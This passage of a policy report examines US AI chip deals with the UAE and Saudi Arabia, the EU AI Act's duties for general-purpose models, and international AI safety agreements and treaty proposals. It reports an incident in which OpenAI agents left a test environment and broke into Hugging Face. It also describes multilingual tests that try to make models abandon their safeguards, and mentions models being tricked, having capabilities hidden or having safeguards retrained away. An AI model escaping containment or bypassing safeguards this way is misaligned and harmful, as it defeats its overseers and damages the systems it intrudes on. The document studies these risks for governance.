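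More has been published about G42's own security system, which the UAE has been keen to advertise. In May 2025, *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (Al Otaiba, 2025) promised a "Regulated Technology Environment" for organisations that receive controlled American technology, with regular audits, third-party validation and oversight by both governments. By March 2026 the State Department was describing the system as operational, in a statement reproduced in UAE Preferred's *US-UAE AI Acceleration Working Group Deepens Ironclad Partnership*.

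The agreed requirements include NIST SP 800-53, according to Middle East AI News' *US affirms 'ironclad' commitments in UAE AI Agreement*. NIST SP 800-53 is a public American catalogue of security measures, from controlling who can log in to keeping records of what they do. FedRAMP High, the standard in the AI Diffusion Rule, is a selection from the same catalogue. The bilateral deal therefore uses at least part of a common standard, but users of the catalogue choose which measures to apply, so the deal's security also depends on which ones G42 chooses.

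G42 is also testing a monitoring system called the Common Operating Picture. According to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, it uses cryptography to track every job on G42's computers, down to the individual tokens (the small pieces of text that a language model processes). American partners could check in real time that no forbidden customer was using the chips. If it works, the system would give American officials information that BIS lacks almost everywhere else.

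The system has two weaknesses. Cryptography makes a record hard to alter afterwards, but it cannot expose a Chinese developer that rents chips through a front company. Also, G42, the company under scrutiny, is building the system by choice. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, praised it to Congress but called it "a voluntary framework". Unless a secret licence condition requires G42 to give American officials access, their access depends on its continued willingness to provide it.

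### What changed in July 2026

On 10 July BIS took the UAE off its lists of countries of concern for chemical, biological and missile technology and added it to A:5, the favoured group that includes many NATO members. The UAE belongs to none of the four main export-control groups (Squire Patton Boggs, *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE*, 2026). BIS trusts most A:5 governments to supervise their companies, but in the UAE it approves recipients by name.

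The rule in the Federal Register exempts three kinds of recipient from the chip licence requirement:

- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned corporations or the agencies' contractors.
- G42 and Core42, a cloud and AI company in the G42 group.
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries.

The final recipient and every end user must be on the list. A supplier can send G42 a server without a licence, but needs a licence to send the same server to an unlisted cloud company in Dubai. G42 also needs a licence to pass the server on to that company. An unlisted company can apply to join the list, and the secretary of commerce then has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. BIS also promised to look favourably on licence applications involving MGX,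 an Abu Dhabi investment company.

BIS justified the rule by citing the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner and its support for Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. Reducing bureaucracy was hardly the main purpose, since BIS expects the rule to save about 50 licence applications and $950 in paperwork a year.

Beyond chips, the new status ends restrictions on American support for the UAE's drone programmes. Squire Patton Boggs also found that Emirati government bodies now appear eligible to receive some intrusion software and network surveillance tools without a licence, a consequence that BIS did not highlight.

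### Whether the July rule weakened security

Just Security argues that the United States gave up its oversight of G42 for little in return. G42 can now buy chips without the security conditions or the limits on Chinese customers that the Commerce Department had attached to licences for earlier shipments.

The rule's text supports the central claim. G42's entry on the list authorises it to receive advanced chips and attaches no security standard, reporting duty, audit or limit on quantity. The conditions were attached to the licences, so they do not apply to chips that need no licence. The rule does not mention the November licences, which presumably still govern the chips that G42 bought under them. G42 could therefore have two identical racks of servers in one Abu Dhabi data centre and be obliged to report on only one of them.

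The exemption covers only chips in the UAE, so G42 could not use it to build data centres abroad, contrary to what Just Security implies. Just Security's description of "near-unfettered access" for the government and G42 is also too strong, because listed companies remain subject to part 744 of the export regulations, which requires a licence for certain dangerous uses and blacklisted buyers whatever the destination. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) concludes that the rule does not generally ease chip exports to the UAE, and Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* describes the practical benefits for some companies as more limited than the headlines suggest.

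The rule exempts only ten companies and the government, but the list includes the buyers that want the most chips, so the exemption may cover most of the trade. Hardly any licensing remains for a 5-gigawatt campus run by G42 and American companies. The law firms are right that most Emirati companies gained nothing on chips, and a start-up there faces much the same controls as before.

The criticism about Chinese customers was stronger in July than it is now, because American export rules did not then stop G42 from renting computing power to a Chinese company unless a licence condition forbade it. The November 2026 licence requirement for such rentals should apply to G42 too, because it controls how a buyer uses the chips, and the July rule left controls of that kind in place. This uniform rule thus appears to have restored some of the control that the UAE's special rule had removed, though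 only for rentals above the threshold.

In return, BIS reported, the UAE "reaffirmed" its promise to match its own data centres with investment in American ones. That promise has commercial value, but it was already in the 2025 framework, and BIS announced no new security commitment. Just Security does mention one reported promise, that G42 would become a US company with mostly American owners, which could increase American oversight.

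Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, rejected the criticism, saying that the UAE had built its safeguards with help from the US government and Microsoft and that its new status would not lead it to relax them (蕃新聞 (2026), *美國升級阿聯酋出口地位 Core42稱強化AI供應鏈安全*). The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, ran the headline *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (Combs, 2026).

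Al Kaissi is right that the rule does not dismantle existing safeguards. The contract with Microsoft still binds G42, and its secure environment can keep running. But the rule does not strengthen security either. The American government could previously require safeguards as a condition of each licence. For new chips, those safeguards now depend on G42's contract and goodwill. The change clearly makes compliance harder to verify, because although BIS still has an officer in the UAE, the rule gives that officer no new right to enter G42's data centres or read its records. G42's best reason to keep its commitments is that its exemption will soon expire.

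### Why Saudi Arabia got less

In November 2025 G42 and Humain had equal licences. By July 2026 G42 could buy as many chips as Nvidia would sell it, while Humain still had to apply to BIS. The July rule did not change Saudi Arabia's position, and Just Security expected the kingdom, Israel and other Gulf states to ask for similar treatment.

G42's record is the best justification for the difference. It had removed Huawei's equipment, accepted Microsoft's audits and begun to build a monitoring system, which are all relevant to whether chips will reach China. If BIS had made these steps the test for the exemption, Humain would know how to qualify. BIS did cite the UAE's system for controlling sensitive trade, which is also relevant, but it published no measure on which Saudi Arabia fell short. Its other main reasons, defence ties and help in a war, have little to do with the risk of diversion.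 The exemption also covers every UAE government agency, whether or not it has a security record like G42's.

The bargaining model explains the outcome more easily than risk does. The UAE offered support during the war and promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States. Saudi Arabia won looser nuclear terms than the UAE. The UAE can ask for equal treatment under a clause in its 2009 nuclear agreement, but the July rule gives Saudi Arabia no similar right for chips.

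Critics suspect that a private investment also influenced the UAE deal. Four days before President Trump took office in 2025, investors linked to the UAE put half a billion dollars into World Liberty Financial, a Trump family cryptocurrency company. A report by Democratic staff of the Senate Banking Committee lists at least ten later policy actions that benefited the UAE, including access to chips. Helberg rejected the implication at a congressional hearing, saying that the United States wants to export AI chips anyway, and TNW notes that nobody has made a finding of improper conduct. The timing does not prove that the UAE received chips in exchange for the investment. But because BIS set no criterion that other countries could also meet, it cannot easily show that it would have made the same decision without the investment.

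### The April 2027 deadline

G42 and Core42 lose their exemption on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. In its explanation of the rule, BIS says that if they fail to "become U.S. companies" by then, they will have to apply to stay on the list. BIS does not define the phrase, and the note in the regulation that sets the deadline does not include it. The exemptions for the eight American companies have no expiry date.

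Several readings are possible. G42 could register a new company in Delaware, which would cost little and barely change who controls the chips. It could move its headquarters, whose location BIS uses to decide whether a foreign subsidiary counts as Chinese. Or it could sell a majority of its shares, which would give American owners real control over a company that the UAE treats as a national champion. According to a Bloomberg report that TNW relayed in September 2026, G42's executives have held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies and were also considering a new entity in the United States.

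TNW argues that no operator can finance several gigawatts of data centres on a permission it must keep qualifying for, and that only American ownership avoids the need for renewal. The first point is persuasive, but American ownership would not make the exemption permanent. Squire Patton Boggs stresses that the arrangement is administrative and that the United States can revise it quickly. BIS could remove any company from the list, American or not, without asking Congress or the UAE.

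The deadline helps the American side by giving G42 a reason to maintain its safeguards and show that they work. A change of ownership would replace that pressure with legal authority over the parent company. Whether the deadline or the legal authority would protect the chips better depends on what "become" turns out to mean, since a Delaware registration would remove the deadline and give the United States very little authority.

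Politics could also end the arrangement early. According to Just Security, the UAE's new status is vulnerable to a change of leadership in Washington, and Democrats, some of whom have attacked the deals, take control of Congress in January. The UAE has little protection against this because it gave investment pledges and military support in return for a regulation with no guaranteed duration.

### Could the Gulf deals become a model?

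Soliman sees the November licences as a blueprint, a "plug-and-play" arrangement that the other Gulf states, East Africa and South Asia could use to obtain American AI technology. He thinks clear standards would encourage them to choose it over Chinese alternatives. Morgan Lewis expects the July rule to become the template for other strategic partners. Squire Patton Boggs is more cautious and finds nothing in the text to indicate whether BIS intends to use the model elsewhere. The cautious view fits better so far, because BIS tightened the rules when it next changed them for a group of countries, in November.

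These deals were not especially fast, although speed is a common argument for separate deals. A year passed between the framework and G42's first chips, mostly because American agencies disagreed. The Gulf's main speed advantage was in construction. In a model by two of the Just Security writers, connecting a 100-megawatt data centre took about 22 months in the UAE before the war, slightly less than in the United States. Iranian missiles and drones have since hit data centres in the UAE and Bahrain. When the model includes a six-month delay, higher construction costs and war insurance, returns on building in the UAE fall below those in the United States. None of the published security terms covers the risk of missile attack.

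The argument for tailored terms is better. BIS could hardly have required token-by-token monitoring from every data centre in the world before anyone had built it, but one eager buyer could agree to try. Helberg has suggested extending the system to Pax Silica, a group of countries the State Department brought together to secure supply chains for AI, chips and minerals. That would turn a bilateral experiment into a common standard, but the group's members are not yet treated alike. The UAE and Singapore both belong, and within five months BIS exempted Emirati companies from licences and put Singapore under a new licence requirement.

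The deals have also moved at least one important buyer, G42, away from Chinese suppliers. It gave up Huawei's equipment before it got American chips. Al Otaiba says the UAE is "not hedging", which seems true of its chip purchases but less so of its investments. MGX has invested in a data centre near Paris built around the French AI company Mistral, and Just Security interprets this as a wish to keep options outside both the American and the Chinese systems.

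CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, accepts much of the case for the deals, arguing that they tie Gulf infrastructure to American technology and could carry rules on transparency, security and responsible use into countries that are not democracies. It also warns that without oversight they could become American "in name only". It recommends setting up formal oversight, combining the separate deals into one framework with stated principles, and coordinating that framework with allies.

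Much of the material for such a framework already exists. The NIST catalogue is public, Microsoft and G42 have agreed on a list of subjects, and the November licences gave two buyers the same quantity on the same day. The United States could publish minimum conditions for every buyer and negotiate extra terms, such as G42's monitoring, separately. American negotiators would then have less freedom to trade security conditions for investment or military help, which may be why they have not done this.

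### The American AI Exports Program

The American AI Exports Program, which President Trump created by executive order in July 2025, comes closest to a common framework, but its purpose is to export American AI. It promotes "full-stack" packages, which combine chips and data centres with the data systems, models and applications that run on them. Groups of companies propose packages for particular countries, and the government can support the proposals it selects with financing and diplomacy. CSET quotes Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, as saying that he wanted "the entire world to be running on an American artificial intelligence stack".

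The order's security terms are weak. Companies must comply with export controls and with American policies on who may use the technology, as Morgan Lewis notes, but those duties apply to any exporter. Companies must also propose measures to secure the models and systems in their package, but the order sets no common standard for those measures and gives no outside inspector the right to check them. Because the order relies on existing export law, it also protects least where BIS has granted an exemption. A package for G42 would satisfy the order without any of the conditions in the November licences.

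The programme is nevertheless more open than the Gulf deals, because companies can propose a package for Kenya as easily as for the UAE under the same order. It is no more durable, because a later president can revoke an executive order as easily as BIS can amend a list. The order also leaves safety to the seller. If a hospital in Nairobi bought an American package that included a diagnostic model, the order would not require anyone to test the model on Kenyan patients or report its mistakes.

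## Rules and agreements on the safety of AI models

The European Union requires American and Chinese developers, as well as European ones, to test AI models before releasing them. The chip rules and the Gulf deals impose no such requirement. Governments have also tried a treaty, a voluntary reporting scheme and agreements between national testing institutes, but most of these contain promises to cooperate and place no obligations on developers.

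### The EU's duties for the most capable models

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and which other companies build into their own products. Every developer of such a model must document it and have a policy for respecting copyright. Developers face four more duties if a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. They must:

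- evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce the systemic risks;
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator;
- protect the model and the computers that hold it against attackers.

Protecting the model is a security requirement, and the other duties are safety requirements.

The details are in a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Companies may also show compliance in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). However, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says that companies that sign have less paperwork and more legal certainty.

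The Code's safety and security chapter is relevant only to the few companies with systemic-risk models. A company that follows it sets in advance the level of risk it would refuse to accept, tests each model against that level, and sends the AI Office a report on the model. It has to consider at least four dangers: help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, large cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of human control over the AI. If an incident occurs, the company must send a first report within two days if its model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five days after a major security breach such as the theft of its weights, and ten days if someone dies.

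Other commitments are vaguer. Commitment 8 requires developers to allocate four responsibilities for risk (oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance), give the people who hold them enough resources, and promote a healthy risk culture. Two companies could meet these requirements in very different ways. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the commitment line by line and adds a detailed checklist, which should make companies easier to compare.

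### Who signed, and who is bound anyway

Kroet (2025) reported that about 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral. By September 2026 the Commission listed 21 full signatories; several small firms were no longer on the list, but the large ones were. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and called the rest "overreach", according to TechInformed. Meta refused to sign, arguing that Europe was on the wrong path. No Chinese company was on the first list, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot were not on the later one either.

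Companies that refuse the Code still have to obey the Act. The law firm Cooley notes that the Act applies to anyone, wherever they are based, who places AI on the EU market or whose AI produces output that people use in the EU. Foreign developers of general-purpose models also have to appoint a representative in the EU. Treating the EU as one government, the Act is a single-government rule that relies on access to customers, whereas American chip rules rely on access to chips.

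That gives the Act more force against a company with large European sales than against one with none. A Chinese developer that publishes its model weights for free has little European revenue to lose. The Act relaxes some paperwork for open models but keeps the duties for systemic risk, so the developer is still legally bound. The Commission could order it to stop offering the model in Europe, but nobody can recall copies people have already downloaded.

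Companies can also change a model after its release. Under guidelines that accompany the Code, a company that modifies someone else's model generally counts as its developer only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power of the original training. Removing a model's safeguards usually takes a tiny fraction of that.

The training threshold has a similar gap, because a model can also become more capable by using more computing power when it answers, such as by trying a problem many times and keeping the best attempt. In Ansari's example, a capability needs 10<sup>26</sup> training operations if the model answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10<sup>24</sup> if it can make repeated attempts. The second model would be at a tenth of the EU's threshold. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk, but it first has to notice the model.

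### What the Commission can check

The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine developers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million. Its evaluators may ask for access to a model and its source code even if no accident has occurred. Malaysia probably could not demand as much from an American developer under its trade agreement.

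The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers in the EU. Mätzler reports that developers with systemic-risk models got extra questions about their four additional duties. The requests went to more than 30 companies, and some concerned copyright, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026). Companies can be fined for incorrect answers.

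A break-in in July had already exposed a weakness in incident reporting. OpenAI's agents left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned about it from a company blog post, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026). It is debatable whether the Act required a report, since its duties mainly concern models placed on the European market. Ansari cites a legal analysis that finds the Act exempts models used internally only in narrow cases, but adds that nobody has worked out how its duties would apply to them in practice.

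The Commission has since become blunter. In September, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In November, it put further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, asking how many incidents had happened, whether they had affected the EU, what the companies had changed, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

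The main difficulty, which three civil society groups identify in an open letter to EU leaders, is that the strictest obligations depend on what developers report about themselves. A company reports how much computing power it used for training and how its model performed in tests, and a regulator without its own testers has to take its word. The groups ask the EU to build the capacity to verify such claims. On paper, the Act meets the verifiability test better than any of the chip deals, but the Commission has only just begun to use its powers.

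### Which dates the EU postponed

The AI Act also regulates "high-risk" uses of AI, such as sorting job applications or controlling a medical device. Industry and several member states argued that companies could not prepare for these rules because the technical standards were unfinished. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the original deadlines. Cooley lists the changes:

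| Rules | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring, education and law enforcement | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI safety components in products such as toys and medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable labels on the output of systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
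| AI Office's enforcement powers | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

The delay mainly affects people who deal with AI in a job interview or a hospital. Lawmakers did not change the rules for the most capable models, even though the standards for testing those models are no more settled. The amending law also tightened some rules. It banned AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, as well as systems that could foreseeably produce such images and lack reasonable safeguards.

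Enforcement of the high-risk rules falls mostly to the EU's 27 member states, which could apply them differently. According to Yicai, only eight had told the Commission their contact point by March 2026, though the deadline was August 2025. The amending law partly avoids this problem by giving the AI Office sole authority across the EU over most products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as a chatbot.

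### How a laboratory outside the EU could test for it

Some high-risk products need a certificate from an independent testing body before they go on sale. Article 39 of the EU AI Act allows a body outside the EU to issue it if the body's country has an agreement with the EU and the body meets the same requirements as a European one or ensures an equivalent level of compliance. With such an agreement, a laboratory in Osaka could test the AI software in a Japanese scanner, and a hospital in Spain could buy the scanner without a second test.

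Article 39 of the EU AI Act provides for a form of mutual recognition, an approach that worked for telephones but took two decades for inspections of medicine factories. Part of that delay came from having to decide whether two different sets of requirements were equally strict. Article 39 avoids this problem because both sides would apply the EU's requirements, though they would still have to agree on who assesses the laboratories.

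The article has a narrow scope. Most companies that sell hiring or education software assess their own products, so a foreign laboratory would have nothing to certify. General-purpose models do not need an outside certificate either. The Code generally expects developers of systemic-risk models to bring in independent evaluators, who can come from any country without an agreement. The Commission can also appoint independent experts, including members of its scientific panel, to examine a model on its behalf. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote the 2023 proposal to certify states for AI, now chairs that panel.

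### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence aims to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and it places obligations on governments, not companies (Council of Europe, 2024).

A government that joins must have measures to identify, assess and reduce the risks of AI. The measures must require testing before first use and after major changes, but only "where appropriate". People whose rights an AI system affects must be able to complain to an authority, and each country needs an independent body to oversee compliance. Governments must also consider whether to ban particular uses.

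The convention does not cover defence, governments need not apply it to AI that protects national security, and it mostly exempts research on systems that are not yet available. Governments must apply the full rules to their own agencies, but they can either hold private companies to the same principles or take "other appropriate measures". Norway chose the principles, and Ukraine chose other measures. The EU will use the AI Act. Two members could therefore treat the same American developer quite differently and both comply.

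The treaty has weak checks on compliance. Each government reports to the others within two years of joining and periodically afterwards. The members can make recommendations and help settle disputes, but nobody can inspect a country, and a government can leave on little more than three months' notice. Convention 108 started with much the same limits, though it gained dozens of members.

The AI convention has not yet taken effect. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* showed in October 2026 that the EU and 20 states, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan and Israel, had signed it. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May (Council of Europe, 2026). The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. The EU is not a member, so its ratification does not count toward those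 three. Even if four more signatories ratified in December 2026, the convention would not take effect before 1 April 2027.

The treaty is easiest to accept for countries whose conduct it would change least. The EU gave up little by ratifying it, because it already had the AI Act. The United States has no comparable law, so its government would have to build a risk-management system and an independent overseer if it joined.

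### The G7's reporting scheme

In October 2023 the G7 countries agreed on a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI as part of the Hiroshima AI Process. The voluntary code asks developers to test their models, report on the models' limits, secure the weights and share information about incidents. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, opened a reporting scheme so that outsiders could see what companies were doing.

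Companies answer a common questionnaire on subjects such as how they find risks, protect their models, handle incidents and label AI-generated content, and the OECD publishes the answers. The first round, in April 2025, had 20 reports, including ones from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, several large Japanese companies and some much smaller organisations. The EU's Code has about as many signatories, and Meta and the main Chinese developers were absent from both.

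Readers can use the reports to compare policies because companies answer the same questions. For example, one company may describe outside testing before each release while another mentions only testing by its own staff. But the OECD does not audit the answers, and a reader cannot tell whether the testing was any good, whether the company skipped it under time pressure, or what the testers found. The scheme therefore fails the verifiability test, as self-certification does.

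It may be most useful as a common form. A government that wanted to ask developers the same questions under legal penalty would already have a draft. Japan and the EU, both G7 participants, could accept one set of answers, so companies would not have to describe the same tests twice.

### Agreements between two governments

Britain and the United States set up the first AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models, after a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. On 1 April 2024 the two countries signed a memorandum of understanding under which the institutes would develop a shared approach to testing, explore staff exchanges, and carry out at least one joint test on a publicly available model.

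In late 2024 the US and UK AI Safety Institutes published joint reports on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on OpenAI's o1, both of which they had tested before release. The tests covered subjects such as biology, cyberattacks and software development, and depended on the companies' consent. The memorandum between the institutes is not legally binding and could not have required either company to hand over a model.

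The United States signed a technology agreement with Britain in September 2025 and others with Japan and South Korea that October. Under these agreements, the US AI Safety Institute, by then renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would work with its partner in each country on measuring what advanced models can do. The agreements also cover quantum computing, nuclear energy and other fields, so matters other than AI can affect whether they last. In December 2025 newspapers reported that American officials had suspended the British agreement because of disputes over trade, including food standards and a British tax on digital services.

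The best-known understanding on AI between the United States and China is even more limited. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. This is a useful statement about perhaps the most dangerous use of AI, but neither side can check the other's command systems, and the statement doesn't cover how companies test models.

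| Arrangement | Legal force in December 2026 | What it requires of developers | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding | Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, security | AI Office can question developers and examine models |
| Council of Europe convention | Not in force as of October 2026 | Nothing directly; governments decide | Reports between governments |
| G7 reporting scheme | Voluntary | Answers to a questionnaire | None |
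| UK–US memorandum of 2024 | Not binding | Nothing | Tests, if the company agrees |
| Technology agreements of 2025 | Not binding | Nothing | Tests, if the company agrees |
| US–China statement of 2024 | Not binding | Nothing | None |

The bilateral deals among these arrangements contain no safety obligations, although bilateral deals can be binding on other subjects. Malaysia and Taiwan accepted binding clauses on export controls, the subject American negotiators cared about most. On testing, the negotiators asked partners only to cooperate, possibly because a binding clause would have raised the question of what American companies had to do at home.

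British and American officials tested two leading AI models within nine months of signing a bilateral memorandum. At that point, the signatories of the Council of Europe's convention were still deciding whether to ratify it, and the convention has not led to any such tests.

### Can two laboratories get the same result?

An agreement to accept another country's tests only makes sense if both countries' laboratories would reach the same verdict on the same model. The best evidence on this comes from joint testing by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Ten members launched the network in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The mostly Chinese report on global governance by Zeng and colleagues lists the joint testing among the practical steps countries have taken.

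| Exercise | Institutes | Models | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | Academic knowledge, made-up answers about a supplied text, several languages |
| Multilingual test, 2025 | Nine members, led by Singapore | Two open-weight models | Safeguards in ten languages |
| Agent test, 2025 | Nine members, led by Singapore and the United Kingdom | Open and closed models | Leaks of sensitive information, fraud, cyberattacks |

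The multilingual test is the most informative about safeguards. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts into languages including Cantonese, Farsi, Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu. They used the prompts to try to get the models to help with violent or non-violent crime, breach someone's privacy, infringe copyright or abandon their safeguards. Both another AI model and human reviewers marked the answers.

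Safeguards and the reliability of the automated marking both varied with the language and the kind of harm. The institutes concluded that they needed translations suited to the local culture, clearer instructions for human reviewers, and closer checks on the AI that did the marking. A model could therefore pass in English and fail in Kiswahili, so a country that relies on tests done abroad has reason to ask which languages the testers used.

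These tests do not give a margin of error between laboratories. Different people reviewed each language, so a lower score in one language may mean a weaker safeguard or a stricter reviewer. In the agent test, the institutes focused on methods rather than results because they were still learning how to test systems that take many steps and use tools.

Laboratories using identical methods would still sometimes disagree by chance. Suppose a treaty requires models to refuse at least 90 percent of harmful requests, and a model's true rate is exactly 90 percent. If two laboratories each test 100 requests, one may easily count 87 refusals and the other 93. Each has a roughly even chance of passing the model, so they will disagree about half the time. With 10,000 requests, both would almost certainly measure between 89 and 91 percent, but they could still disagree about whether a model this close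 to the threshold passes. Testing more requests also doesn't correct for differences in translation or marking.

These exercises support modest agreements in which two institutes share methods, examine the same model and discuss why their numbers differ. The exercises don't yet support a rule that a pass in one country automatically counts in another. In *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), Rebecca Scholefield and colleagues quote the British institute's warning that evaluations cannot act as a "certification" function.

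### Proposals for binding treaties

Scholefield and colleagues collected the reasons researchers give for preferring international agreements to national laws. The supply chain for AI hardware crosses many borders, so no country can verify compliance alone. Harm from an accident or cyberattack can also cross borders. Governments that fear falling behind may neglect safety unless their competitors accept the same limits.

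Most of the proposals they reviewed would regulate models above a certain amount of training compute, as the EU does. The thresholds differ enormously:

| Proposal | Lowest threshold, in operations | Time on 1,000 H100 chips at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | 10<sup>21</sup> | 17 minutes |
| Bilge | 10<sup>23</sup> | 28 hours |
| Trager and colleagues | 10<sup>24</sup> | 12 days |
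| PauseAI, a campaign group | 10<sup>25</sup> | 117 days |

A single H100 chip could reach the lowest compute threshold in about 12 days, so a treaty at that level would cover many university laboratories, more than inspectors could watch. A high threshold is much easier to enforce because few operators have enough chips, but it has to fall as training becomes more efficient.

Some proposals add a second threshold, above which only a joint international laboratory could train models. Tolga Bilge would have this laboratory train models using between 10<sup>23</sup> and 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and would prohibit anything larger. By most estimates, training GPT-4, released in 2023, took nearly 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, so companies in several countries would have to stop work they are already doing. In Verdier's terms, the countries with the leading companies would be very expensive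 to bring into such a treaty.

Treaty proposals also differ on whether a model should have to be shown to be dangerous or shown to be safe. Scholefield and colleagues describe Luca Righetti's argument that passing a dangerous-capability test does not show a model to be dangerous. A model that answers biology questions well may still be little help to an amateur trying to make a weapon. Righetti suggests working backwards from evidence that would persuade policymakers to act, such as a controlled trial of whether amateurs get further with a model's help. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would make developers prove that a model is safe, as companies in other hazardous industries must do for their products.

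Righetti's approach suits a government that needs public support before it can stop a company, but a trial takes time, and the model may already be in use. Miotti and Wasil's approach is more cautious, but nobody yet knows what test would prove a general-purpose model safe, so in practice their rule could work as a ban. A treaty could start by requiring only that testers get access before release, which both approaches need.

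Other researchers would build the limit into the chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" with three parts: hardware that prevents excessive training runs, a global register that tracks chips, and laws on who may make and buy them. The paper compares the system to income tax, where the law defines what people owe, employers withhold it from wages, and auditors check afterwards. Similarly, licences and limits in the chips would block most forbidden training runs, and inspections would look for the rest.

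Their tax comparison is helpful because it separates prevention from checking, and the November chip rule provides too little of either. But Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that the hardware features are not all ready, and the millions of chips already in data centres don't have them. Buyers would also have to accept a chip that a foreign authority could limit, and those who already worry about American export licences are likely to worry more about such a chip.

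### Limiting how models are run

Limits on training don't affect a model that already exists, so Ansari asks what governments could do when people run it. For example, cloud companies could identify their customers and keep records of large users. But misuse is harder to detect than secret training, which takes thousands of chips for months. Misusing a finished model may take only a stream of ordinary-looking requests, perhaps through many accounts. Monitoring those requests closely would also intrude on other users' privacy.

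Ansari also distinguishes between the people who might cheat. A developer may hide what a model can do, a company that hosts the model may lie about which one it is running, a user may trick the model, and somebody who retrains it may remove its safeguards. Retraining defeats the controls inside the model, but controls outside it, such as a cloud company's power to close an account, can still work. Without inspectors, none of these controls would make a capable state comply with a treaty.

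One argument for a bilateral treaty between the United States and China, whose companies make most of the leading models, is that two governments may accept inspectors more readily than a hundred would. Rival countries have agreed to intrusive checks before. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's missile sites and watched the destruction of more than 2,600 missiles. But a bilateral treaty can end when one country leaves. The United States accused Russia of breaking the 1987 treaty and withdrew in 2019, after which neither country was bound by it.

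Copies of a model are far harder to count than missiles, and a treaty between the United States and China would not bind a French developer or anyone who had already downloaded the weights of a Chinese model. The two governments could try to bring other countries in later through their control of chips, but those countries might reasonably object to rules that two competitors had written for them.

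A multilateral treaty would have more legitimacy, though not necessarily more active members. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, finds that there are many international frameworks on AI, but only a few states participate continuously in the most important ones. Companies and civil society groups join the discussions, but governments make the decisions, most of which are not binding. Zeng and colleagues, who favour the United Nations, also point to China's proposal for a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization.

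The EU renewed its push for a global AI pact after the November 2026 US midterm elections, Uuk reports, citing the Financial Times. European officials hope that a weakened President Trump and public anger at technology companies will make agreement easier, and they are raising the subject in the G7, the G20 and the UN. Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI, which the open letter asked EU leaders to support. Its name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, through which regulators coordinate rules for banks. The Financial Stability Board cannot bind its members and relies on each government to put its standards into national law.
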